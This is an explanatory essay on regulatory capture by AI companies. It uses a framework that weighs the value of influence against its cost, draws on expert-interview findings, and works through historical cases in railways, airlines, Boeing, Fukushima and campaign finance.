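# Regulatory capture by AI companies: how lobbying, persuasion and control of testing work, and what they cost

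## What is regulatory capture, and how can it be told from ordinary influence?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes public rules, or their enforcement, for its own benefit and against the public interest. Economists and political scientists have looked for it since the mid-twentieth century in industries including railways, airlines, banking and medicines. In the 2020s, critics began to accuse companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) of it too. These companies advise governments on rules for their own products, hire former officials as lobbyists, and pay for much of the research that officials read. Some critics fear that the companies will obtain rules that keep rivals out, while others fear that they will escape almost all regulation.

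A company's decision to pursue a policy depends on two quantities: the stake (V), which is what the policy outcome is worth to the company, and the price of influence (C), which is what it costs the company to bring that outcome about. Influence pays when V is greater than C. Revenue (R), which is what a company takes in from sales in a period, is not part of this comparison, but people often use it to guess a company's power over its regulators. They assume that a firm with small sales cannot count for much beside banks and oil companies, and that a firm with enormous sales can buy whatever rules it likes.

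Two invented companies show why revenue doesn't predict whether a firm will get the rule it wants unless we also know C, the cost of securing that rule. Company A sells $50 million of AI services a year, and an exemption in a pending bill would be worth $2 billion to it over the next decade. If a few lobbyists and a well-connected founder can secure the exemption for $2 million, A spends 4% of a year's revenue and gets a thousand times its money back. Company B sells $50 billion a year and wants the same exemption, also worth $2 billion to it. But voters are now angry about the subject, and winning over enough legislators would take at least $5 billion. B could afford that, but it would be spending more than the exemption is worth, so it doesn't get the rule. There may even be no sum that would win enough votes, in which case C is effectively infinite.

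Revenue can give some indication of V, and it limits what a company can spend if the company has no other source of funds. The economist George Stigler similarly argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that the income of occupations seeking state protection indicates how much they stand to gain, but matters as a source of funds only where capital markets work badly. A company that can raise money from investors doesn't have to fund its political spending from sales. A company's spending can also differ from C, because money spent on a failed campaign doesn't show what success would have cost. The claim here is that revenue is a poor guide to power over regulators because C can be far below V. Evidence is needed to show whether it usually is for AI companies.

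### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Stigler proposed treating regulation as a product with buyers and sellers, at a time when many economists assumed that governments regulate to protect the public from market failures. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. A state can give an industry money, keep new rivals out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected a powerful industry to prefer keeping rivals out to receiving cash, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He put the cost of US oil import quotas to the public at $5 billion a year or more, when half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The public's loss can therefore be much larger than V.

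In Stigler's market, political parties sell favourable legislation for the votes and resources they need. Each favour costs a voter too little to be worth studying, while the industry that wants it has a strong reason to organise. Stigler thought that the cost of obtaining legislation probably rises with an industry's size, but less than proportionally, so the smallest industries cannot take part unless they have some special advantage. Size therefore matters in his theory, but his own figures gave this only modest support. In his pooled data on when US states began to license various occupations, an occupation's concentration in large cities, which makes organising easier, was clearly associated with earlier licensing, but its share of the workforce was not. He called the results "not robust", and they are too weak to settle the question.

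The thesis did not last long as a general law. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that within a few years the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and in the same period had adopted a wave of environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought. The question of who gains from a rule, and how they came to get it, survived.

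### A wider definition, and two directions

Later scholars loosened the tie between capture and protection from competition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the fullest study of capture in AI, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a government that writes a bad AI law out of its own ignorance has not been captured, and a company that successfully lobbies for a sensible law has exercised influence without doing harm.

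The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They require that regulation move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry intend the shift and act to produce it. On their account, a rule that suits an industry is not proof of capture, because it could also result from mistakes, coincidence or good policy. They accept that this test will miss some real cases, but consider that less dangerous than seeing capture where there is none, which they think people now do far too readily.

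Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. In entry-barring capture, the kind Stigler had in mind, industry influence produces strict rules that incumbents can meet and newcomers cannot. Suppose that a large AI company persuades a legislature to require a $40 million annual audit of anyone who trains a chatbot, although a $1 million audit would find the same faults. The large company can easily afford the audit, but a start-up with $30 million in the bank has to close. In weakening capture, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", industry influence removes, delays or softens rules or their enforcement. Suppose that a bill would make outside experts test each new model before release, but AI companies persuade legislators to let each developer test its own models and publish a summary. A dangerous fault then goes unreported. Both examples are invented, and the harm to the public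 is assumed. In real cases, the hard part of identifying capture is showing that the public was harmed.

A barrier to entry does not by itself establish capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules with real benefits for health or safety can also favour large firms, as when the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective weighs most on small innovators. Weakening a rule does not by itself establish capture either, because some rules should be removed.

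Public argument about AI has mostly concerned entry barriers. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for one technology tend to entrench incumbents, because the best-organised companies help to shape the rules that were supposed to restrain them. He would leave AI mostly to general law on fraud, contract and injury. This is a coherent answer to capture that bars entry, but it would also suit a company that wanted to avoid new rules. Carpenter and Moss also give a reason to think that weakening rules is easier than obtaining entry barriers. A whole industry can unite behind lighter rules, which save every firm money, whereas an entry barrier sets some firms against others. If they are right, C is generally lower for weakening than for exclusion.

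### The channels, and what 17 experts said about them

Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of influence. Those that act directly on officials fall into four groups. Personal engagement covers lobbying, private meetings and the use of procedure to stall. Incentives include donations, gifts, threats and the prospect of a job. Information covers what officials learn and which problems they discuss. Culture, the vaguest group, covers officials' tendency to believe people they resemble, know or admire. Companies can also work through intermediaries, such as academics, think tanks, journalists, and the private auditors and standards bodies that do part of a regulator's job. This indirect influence is capture only if the intermediary then shifts policy.

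Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, defines capture more narrowly, classing bribes and promises of a career after government as corruption instead. The distinction matters little for judging outcomes, since a bad rule harms the public equally whether an official was bribed or charmed, but it matters more for choosing a remedy, because there are already criminal laws against corruption.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which channels AI companies use in the United States. They spoke with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant to AI policy.

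| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers, who then inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Trade on technical or social prestige | 7 |
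| Media capture | Shape coverage that officials and voters see | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flood officials with submissions | 1 |

The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how well it works, and they are limited evidence because they come from a small, hand-picked group responding to a prompted list. Still, donations, the channel with the most visible cost, rank well below agenda-setting and the management of information, and a company does not have to buy the information it withholds. Published totals of political spending may therefore miss a good part of what companies do.

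The experts' concerns about the direction of capture differed from those in the public debate. Most worried that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, and only three mentioned the use of AI policy to affect competition. Two of those three doubted that this was happening. One, at a think tank, said that AI developers were not trying to build competitive barriers at that stage because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That premise no longer holds, and even in 2024 small revenue did not imply a lack of motive, because a company's stake in the rules lay largely in sales it hoped to make later. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the expense already keeps most rivals out.

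Most of the interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI at the time, though many disliked how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues warn against declaring capture while the debate is still going on. The interview finding dates from before the United States, Britain or the European Union began enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, and it does not cover the years since.

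### Four questions for any alleged case

The definitions above reduce to a test that can be put to a particular law, delay or decision:

1. What did the company want?
2. What changed?
3. Would it have changed anyway?
4. Did the public lose?

It is hard to establish what a company wanted, because public statements are poor evidence. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Motives for supporting a rule also vary. One of their interviewees thought some companies sincerely cared about public safety. A former congressional staffer suspected that large firms like to see their existing practices written into law, which obliges competitors to catch up while the large firms change nothing.

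The change may be in the text of a law, in its enforcement, or in the institutions behind it, as when an agency loses the budget it needs to act. In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom (2013) advises looking hardest at small decisions. US agencies must announce a new rule and invite comment on it, which warns opponents, but they can decide not to prosecute a company without any such notice, and courts seldom review that decision.

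Most accusations of capture fail to show that the change would not have happened anyway. Stigler found that in the early 1930s US states with short railway hauls, where lorries competed most directly with trains, set tighter weight limits on lorries, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report a rival explanation. States with long hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy lorries endangered fewer of them, and a legislature that cared only about safety would have set the same limits. AI bills raise a similar problem. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the Congress of 2023–24. Most bills in any Congress fail, with or without lobbyists, so the failure of one that a company opposed is weak evidence that the company blocked it. A late amendment that matches the company's own draft would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

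Engstrom thinks the evidence for capture in its classic form is consistently poor, and notes that concentrated interests often lose. He may be right about the studies he considered, but poor evidence of capture does not show that capture is absent, and he acknowledges that scholars may have been looking in the wrong places.

Whether the public lost is the most disputed of the four. The experts interviewed in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and empowering communities, and these can conflict. If a legislature delays a safety-testing rule by a year at the industry's request, the public has lost on harm prevention but may have gained on innovation. As Engstrom says, almost any policy can be described in some way as serving the public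 interest.

One way around this, which Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, is to take the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well when an agency fails to carry out a law, but not when the complaint is about the law itself or the lack of one, as it often is in AI. Carpenter and Moss offer a more modest requirement, that anyone alleging capture must state an account of the public interest specific enough for someone else to show it wrong. A verdict then takes the form "the public lost, if preventing harm is what counts", and readers who rank the goals differently can see where they disagree.

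Capture also comes in degrees. A rule that industry has weakened may still leave people better off than no rule would, and Carpenter and Moss expect this to be the common case. The remedy is then to repair the rule. There is a case for abolishing a regulation or starting again only when influence has distorted it so badly that it does net harm.

Regulators have good reason to hear from AI companies, which know things about their systems that officials cannot learn elsewhere. Without that information, regulators would write worse rules. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, supports this point with a formal model. In the model, an interest group supplies more information when it has some chance of swaying the official, so an official whom nobody can sway ends up less well informed. The best appointee starts out more hostile to the industry than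 the politician making the appointment, but can be won over if the industry improves the quality of policy. Still, industry expertise tends to come with self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange was represented by former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. The staffer said their evidence mixed useful information with points that suited the company, and legislators had to tell them apart on the spot.

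### Who makes the rules for AI

In December 2026, a company that wants to change the rules on AI has three main places to do it. US states, including California and New York, have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The federal government sets technical standards, buys AI systems and enforces older laws that also cover AI, and Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, a power called preemption. The European Union has the AI Act, a single law for all its member states, and the European Commission is in charge of its rules on general-purpose models. A company's win in one place need not carry over to the others, but a federal law that preempts state laws can reverse its losses in several states at once. Carpenter and Moss list preemption among the ways regulation has been weakened before.

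## How have earlier industries captured their regulators?

Critics accuse US railways and airlines of using regulation to keep rivals out, and Boeing and Japan's nuclear operators of weakening the safety rules that applied to them. Historians, auditors and official inquiries have studied all four cases at length. Their work shows fairly well what each industry wanted and what it got, but it is less conclusive on whether the industry's efforts caused the outcome, and it seldom estimates the cost in money.

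### Railways, and the lorries that threatened them

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to restrain the railways, after years of complaints from farmers and commercial shippers about high and discriminatory rates. The railways fought it at first. Samuel Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) describes how the commission later came to depend on them. In his account, this did not require bribery, because an agency needs political allies to protect its budget, powers and independence. After the First World War the ICC was losing its original allies. The worst abuses had ended, shippers had lost interest, and farm groups had lost strength as the country urbanised. The railways had decided to live with regulation and became the only group that consistently supported the commission, which protected their interests in return.

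The railways' support was valuable to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In 1950 the US president proposed near-identical reorganisations of several commissions, putting the administration of each under a chairman he chose. Railway witnesses and their associates dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Five days later the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission survived.

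According to Huntington, the railways got generous rates in return for their support. In the later 1920s freight rates were about 165% of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices were about 140% of theirs. Wholesale prices then fell by more than 30% in the Depression, but freight rates never dropped more than 11% below their 1929 level. Huntington called the gap a measure of the price of railway support. It is a rough measure, because wholesale prices are not the railways' costs and Congress had told the commission in 1920 to set rates that gave the industry a fair return. By 1950 inflation had closed the gap.

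The extension of the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers to trucking is better evidence of capture. Trucks were taking the railways' freight, and the railways wanted the commission to control them. The commission reported in 1932 that shippers had made almost no demand for protection against high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railways, which wanted minimum rather than maximum charges. The commission endorsed regulation anyway, and representatives of the railway executives' association helped to draft the legislation. Most trucking firms opposed it at first, and farm organisations and most industrial shippers continued to oppose it. Congress passed it as the Motor Carrier Act in 1935.

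*The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport* (Nelson, 1965) reports that under the commission's new powers, a new firm needed a certificate, and to get one it generally had to show that existing carriers were physically unable to handle the traffic. An offer to carry the goods more cheaply did not count in its favour. Existing firms could claim a right to continue, but they had to prove every part of their past operations, and the commission often cut down the list of goods they could carry. Huntington found that from 1937 to 1940 the commission also made trucking firms, but not railways, justify their competitive rate cuts.

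Congress might well have regulated trucking without the railways' help. In the public-interest account given by the Federal Bar Association (2015), the number of trucks grew from 700 in 1904 to more than 600,000 in 1918, and overcapacity, accidents and bankruptcies led many states to act. In 1925 the Supreme Court stopped the states from regulating haulage across their borders, so only Congress could regulate it. This explains why there was a federal law, but it explains less well why the law let the commission turn away cheaper carriers. According to *Antitrust Issues In The Motor Transportation Industry*, the federal official whose reports lay behind the act listed protecting the railways as one of its three purposes, along with stabilising the trucking industry and supporting organised labour. Because favouring the railways was a declared policy, their gain is easier to establish, but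 legislators may also have knowingly chosen that policy in the middle of a depression.

The regulation limited who could enter the trucking business, and customers paid substantially more as a result. Econlib's entry on trucking, by the economist Thomas Gale Moore, reports that products exempt from regulation travelled at rates 20 to 40% below those for the same products under ICC control. By the 1970s the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. These prices are a rare direct measure of V, because they show what access to the protected market was worth to a buyer. The sellers were trucking firms, not railways. The trucking industry had mostly opposed the 1935 act, but it now owned valuable rights that depended on the act, and by 1980 its trade association was defending the system. C is much harder to find, because the railways relied largely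 on testimony, drafting and praise rather than money.

### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress set up in 1938, decided which airlines could fly between which US cities, and airlines needed its approval for their fares. It gave routes to the 16 airlines already flying and had refused nearly a hundred petitions from new ones by the mid-1970s. Eleven large carriers, known as trunk airlines, flew almost 90% of domestic passenger traffic in 1974.

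The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had no power over flights within a single state, so fares within California and Texas could be compared with the fares it regulated. Pacific Southwest Airways in California and Southwest Airlines in Texas flew large aircraft on some of the same routes as the regulated airlines, and often charged less. The economist William Jordan compared California routes with routes between north-eastern cities. He concluded that the north-eastern fares of 1965 would have been 32 to 47% lower without the board, as the magazine Reason (1973) reported. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, put the excess at as much as 50 to 100%. The two estimates are close, because a fare that should be 47% lower is 89% too high.

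Jordan had only a few routes to work with. Another economist, Theodore Keeler, built a cost model to cover more, and Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), checked and extended Keeler's work. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* estimated that average fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52% higher than they would have been in a less regulated industry, and that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO presented this as an order of magnitude. It also noted that, in exchange for lower fares, some flights would have been fuller and some routes might have had fewer flights.

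The airlines kept little of this money. In *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?*, the economist Alfred Kahn puts the trunk carriers' average return on equity at only 3% in the first half of the 1970s. They could not compete on price, so they competed on service, mainly by running frequent flights with many empty seats. The money passengers lost went largely toward flying those empty seats. As with the oil quotas Stigler described, V was much smaller than the harm to the public.

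Most airlines almost certainly wanted regulation to continue. As late as 1977, the president of American Airlines, Albert Casey, argued in the AEI Journal on Government and Society that the industry needed regulation to provide order and stability for its long-term investments. It is harder to show that the airlines' wishes produced the board's policy. The law required the board to develop a sound air transport system, prevent destructive competition and encourage competition. Officials who took the first two duties seriously could have protected the existing airlines without pressure from them.

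### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. For decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it selected, paid and managed these employees, while the FAA supervised the unit they worked in. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

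In their final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing badly wanted the FAA to let pilots move to the aircraft without simulator training. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Boeing played down MCAS, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful Boeing had made it. In several instances, Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure.

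Part of this was deception rather than capture. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers. But delegation made the deception easier, since many of the people best placed to notice it worked for Boeing. The House report also describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists at Boeing's urging, in disputes over lightning protection on another airliner and rudder cables on the MAX. Those decisions are closer to weakening capture, because the agency had the information and gave way to Boeing.

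Delegation would have existed without Boeing's lobbying. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best, Congress had supported the practice for decades, and US air travel had become very safe under it. Industry pressed for more delegation, and a law signed three weeks before the first crash pushed the FAA further towards it, but nobody has isolated the lobbying's effect. The crashes killed people, but the settlement measures Boeing's liability, not the harm from delegation. V is the gain a company expects when it makes its choice, and that expectation can be badly wrong, as Boeing lost far more from the 20-month grounding of the fleet than it could have saved on training.

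### Nuclear power in Japan

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and described what had preceded it as regulatory capture. The safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it knew less about reactors than the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission blamed this lack of expertise for the capture and for the repeated postponement of new rules.

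The commission found that TEPCO opposed new safety requirements because they could have interrupted the running of its plants and weakened its position in lawsuits. The company drew out negotiations through the industry's federation. By 2006 both TEPCO and the regulator knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the whole plant, yet the regulator did not make the company prepare for one. The commission also found that in the early 1990s a separate government safety body decided that plants did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

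The utilities captured their regulator mainly through expertise, and career ties probably helped. The ministry disclosed in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had taken jobs with power companies over the previous half-century. Officials therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the utilities, but the disclosure doesn't show that any of them relaxed a rule to get a job.

Whether stricter regulation would have prevented the accident is still disputed. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to people who had fled the area, because the tsunami was so much larger than experts had predicted that defences built to the prediction would probably have failed. The ruling was about damages and did not clear the regulator of having deferred to the industry, but it does affect how much of the accident's cost can be attributed to capture. In 2016 the government put the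 cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. The share due to capture is unknown and may be zero.

### How much proof is enough?

Carpenter and Moss warn that scholars also see capture too readily, often inferring that whoever gained from a rule arranged it. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any regulation redistributes income, so anyone looking for winners is almost certain to find them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped seeking changes to US limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and he presumed that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. But inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law would also explain why they stopped.

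They are also unimpressed by the most famous document in the field, an 1892 letter from the corporate lawyer Richard Olney to a railway president. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view and shield them from hostile laws. The letter records the prediction of one man with an interest in the outcome and is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

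Their own test requires that an industry meant to shift policy, that it acted to do so, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Of the four industries, the railways come closest to meeting this standard, though only on trucking. The ICC identified who was asking for the law, the railways helped write it, and the ICC then used it to exclude cheaper carriers. The freight-rate figures alone would not meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss themselves place the CAB closest of any US agency, but they still consider it unproven that the industry helped cause the agency's policy. At the FAA, the standard could be met for particular decisions, such as overruling specialists, but not for delegation as a whole. In Japan, the commission documented both the lobbying and the delays, which is strong evidence that rules came late, whether or not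 they would have made a difference to the reactors.

Requiring evidence of deliberate action works better for some mechanisms of capture than for others. Drafting a bill leaves documents, but there may be no record when an engineer keeps quiet because his employer pays him, or when an official has come to see the industry's problems as his own.

The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether companies may sell new medicines, so it ought to be a prime target for capture. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) instead explains the agency's conduct largely by its concern for its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and patients. If it approves a dangerous drug, the mistake is easy to see, but few people can identify the patients who suffered because a good drug came late. The agency therefore tends to be cautious, at some expense to drug companies, until somebody draws attention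 to the harm from delay, as AIDS activists did in the late 1980s. Carpenter has also shown in a mathematical model that established firms can do better than newcomers even when nobody has captured the regulator, partly because officials already know more about them.

Like Huntington's account, this one describes an agency that wants its audience's approval. The drug regulator has a large and divided audience, whereas by the 1930s the railways were the group following the ICC most closely. If that is right, an agency is most at risk of capture when only the industry is still watching it.

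### How airline regulation came to an end

Airline regulation collapsed in less than four years after lasting nearly forty. Economists had been comparing interstate fares with fares within California since the 1960s, to little effect. High fares became a political issue early in 1975, when Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, the board had provoked the hearings with guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter flights. The board responded to the hearings by setting up a review committee, which recommended deregulation.

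That October President Ford's administration proposed a bill. Its main points included freedom to vary fares within limits, an end to anticompetitive agreements and, after five years, limited entry into new markets, according to a White House summary (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). The economist Paul MacAvoy (1975), who was advising the president, reported three weeks later that the plan had led the evening news on two of the three television networks and won editorial support in papers across the country.

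President Carter made Kahn chairman of the board in 1977, and Kahn used its existing powers to approve discount fares and open routes. United, the largest airline, broke with the others and supported reform. Each month of freer competition made it harder to argue that competition would be a disaster. In October 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the controls on routes and fares and closed the board at the end of 1984.

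Congress partly deregulated trucking in 1980, in a similar way. Econlib's account emphasizes the commissioners appointed by Ford and Carter, who had already begun to dismantle the rules, so Congress had to act or let the ICC deregulate on its own. The truckers' trade association and the Teamsters union opposed the change and prevented complete deregulation, but operating rights that had sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars became almost worthless. Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, though a deep recession must account for some of that.

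In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), Michael Levine, who had written one of the early studies of California's airlines, concluded from the reversal that bad regulation may be a mistake that legislators correct once enough people hear about it. He also sketched an answer for those who still thought that industries buy their regulation: research had made it easier for voters to find out what regulation was costing them. Both explanations depend on publicity. In terms of V and C, the hearings and headlines made the old rules harder to keep, while the airlines, earning 3%, had less to defend than their passengers had to gain. The truckers had more to lose and fought harder, but they still lost most of it.

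### What AI shares with these industries

Few companies train frontier AI models, and in that respect they resemble the trunk airlines, Japan's power companies and Boeing, the only US maker of large airliners. A small group can agree on what it wants more easily than a large one, and its regulator has few other sources of advice. Capture doesn't require a small industry, though. By Nelson's count, the 1935 act covered about 40,000 existing trucking firms, which ended up defending the barrier that kept new competitors out.

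Fast technical change appears in these histories in two ways. When new technology threatened the railways, they responded by getting an existing regulator to take charge of it. An AI company could try something similar against a cheaper kind of model. Boeing changed its own product, making MCAS more powerful late in development, after the FAA had formed its view of the system. AI developers can change their systems much faster than that. Dickinson argues that regulators of fast-changing technology have to guess where it is going, and that because they lack expertise, they turn to the industry for guidance.

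Because of this dependence on the firms' knowledge, Boeing and Fukushima are closer parallels to AI than the railways are. If an AI developer runs the safety tests on its own model, its employees are in much the same position as the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA. Hiring an outside tester does not remove the problem if the developer pays for the work, as credit-rating agencies showed before the 2008 financial crisis. Election spending hardly figures in the main accounts of the four cases, though the cryptocurrency industry has since spent heavily on elections.

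Capture could also be harder to undo in AI than it was in the airlines, because its effects may be less visible. Cheap tickets from Los Angeles to San Francisco showed passengers every day how much regulation was raising fares elsewhere. The public had no comparable sign of weak safety rules at the FAA and in Japan until aircraft had crashed and reactors had melted down. Weak rules on testing AI could stay hidden in the same way.

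## Why does political influence cost so little compared with what it is worth?

The histories of trucking and air travel give rough figures for what influence was worth (V) but almost none for what it cost (C), because testimony and praise have no recorded price. Campaign donations are easier to count, because US law has required candidates and parties to disclose them in detail since the 1970s. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out how small they were. US campaigns were spending about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. If donors had been buying policy at an ordinary rate of return, they would have received at most $250 million to $300 million worth of it. Tullock's puzzle is why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with the value of the policies at stake.

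The gap was still there a generation later. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) compared several industries' donations in the 2000 election with the federal money those industries received.

| Industry | Donations, 2000 | Federal money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in subsidies to all energy firms |
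| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports |

The right-hand column overstates V, because a defence contractor keeps only part of a contract as profit and the government would buy weapons even if nobody donated. But even if only 1% of the contracts' value depended on politics, that would be about 100 times what the contractors gave.

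The best-known example is the US sugar subsidy, which the House of Representatives voted to keep in 1985 by 267 to 146. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry made a member's yes vote almost certain, and that without the donations the subsidy would have lost by 203 to 210. The General Accounting Office later found that the subsidy moved $1.1 billion a year from consumers to sugar producers and processors. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that $192,000 of contributions bought more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar contributed.

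That price is less reliable than it looks. The $192,000 is exactly $3,000 for each of the 64 votes that Stratmann thought the money had changed, so it seems to leave out the industry's donations to members who would have voted for the subsidy anyway. The $1.1 billion figure comes from 1989 to 1991, after most of the five years had passed. The calculation also assumes that the donations caused the votes.

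### Perhaps donors are not buying anything

Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that $200,000 in donations produced $1 billion a year. If donations reliably earned that much, they argue, other companies would donate too, until the returns fell to an ordinary level. Yet in 2000 about 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, did not have a political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which a company's managers give to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000, and the average was $1,700.

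Individuals gave about $2.4 billion of the nearly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, which is hardly enough to expect a private favour in return. Ansolabehere and colleagues treat these donations as consumption, much like gifts to charity. In their account, people give because they care who wins or because a friend asked them to, and they give more as they grow richer. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in line with personal income. Growth in the state's budget made no further difference, although a larger budget should have attracted more donors if they were investing in favours.

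"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" also looked at whether donations affect how legislators vote. In nearly 40 earlier studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress, three out of four estimates showed either no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The paper's own test used the scores out of 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave members of the House for their votes from 1978 to 1994. With the usual statistical controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a member with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when each member was compared only with their own record in other years.

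On this account, political influence may not be a bargain. Interest groups give little because they get little, so dividing the value of a subsidy by its beneficiaries' donations produces a meaningless number. Politicians can risk disappointing a PAC because they can turn to small donors, who supply most of the extra money when a race is close.

This case is strong on donations and final votes but weaker on other ways of influencing policy. A company may get its clause into a bill before anyone votes on it, or keep the bill from reaching a vote, and neither would show up in voting scores. Comparing each member's votes over time would also miss a long relationship in which neither the donations nor the votes change. Ansolabehere and colleagues note that interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs, and suggest that donations may buy access,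 meaning a chance to put the group's case in person. They also consider that some groups might buy small favours at an ordinary return of perhaps 20%, or want to help elect their friends, and that executives may enjoy mixing with politicians.

Counting more channels of influence raises the total, but it remains small compared with what the influence is worth. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added up campaign donations, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the value of former officials on the payroll and the value to politicians of employees' votes. For large US companies in 2015 and 2016, the total averaged about 0.05% of revenue. The median total was about $2.6 million, while the median chief executive of such a company earned $9.9 million. Campaign donations, the basis of Tullock's puzzle, were the smallest of the five items. The largest was employees'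 votes, which a company does not have to buy. Bombardini and Trebbi left out anonymous political spending and public advertising campaigns because they had no reliable data, so the true total is higher. They also found that the measured total in dollars rose steeply with revenue, though companies of similar size differed a great deal.

### The price of an unopposed request

A lobby may also spend little because little is enough. The standard model of how this could happen comes from Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, who had import tariffs in mind. Their government wants contributions, but it also cares about the welfare of the public, and it chooses the policy that maximises

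contributions + a × welfare,

where a is the number of dollars in contributions that the government would give up to spare the public a loss of one dollar.

Suppose a company wants an exemption that is worth $500 million to it but would cost everyone else $520 million, a net loss to society of $20 million. If a equals 1, the government weighs that loss the same as $20 million in contributions, so any payment above $20 million leaves it better off. C is therefore $20 million, and the company keeps the other $480 million. If V were $5 billion and the net loss were still $20 million, C would still be $20 million, because neither V nor the company's revenue affects the price when the net loss is fixed.

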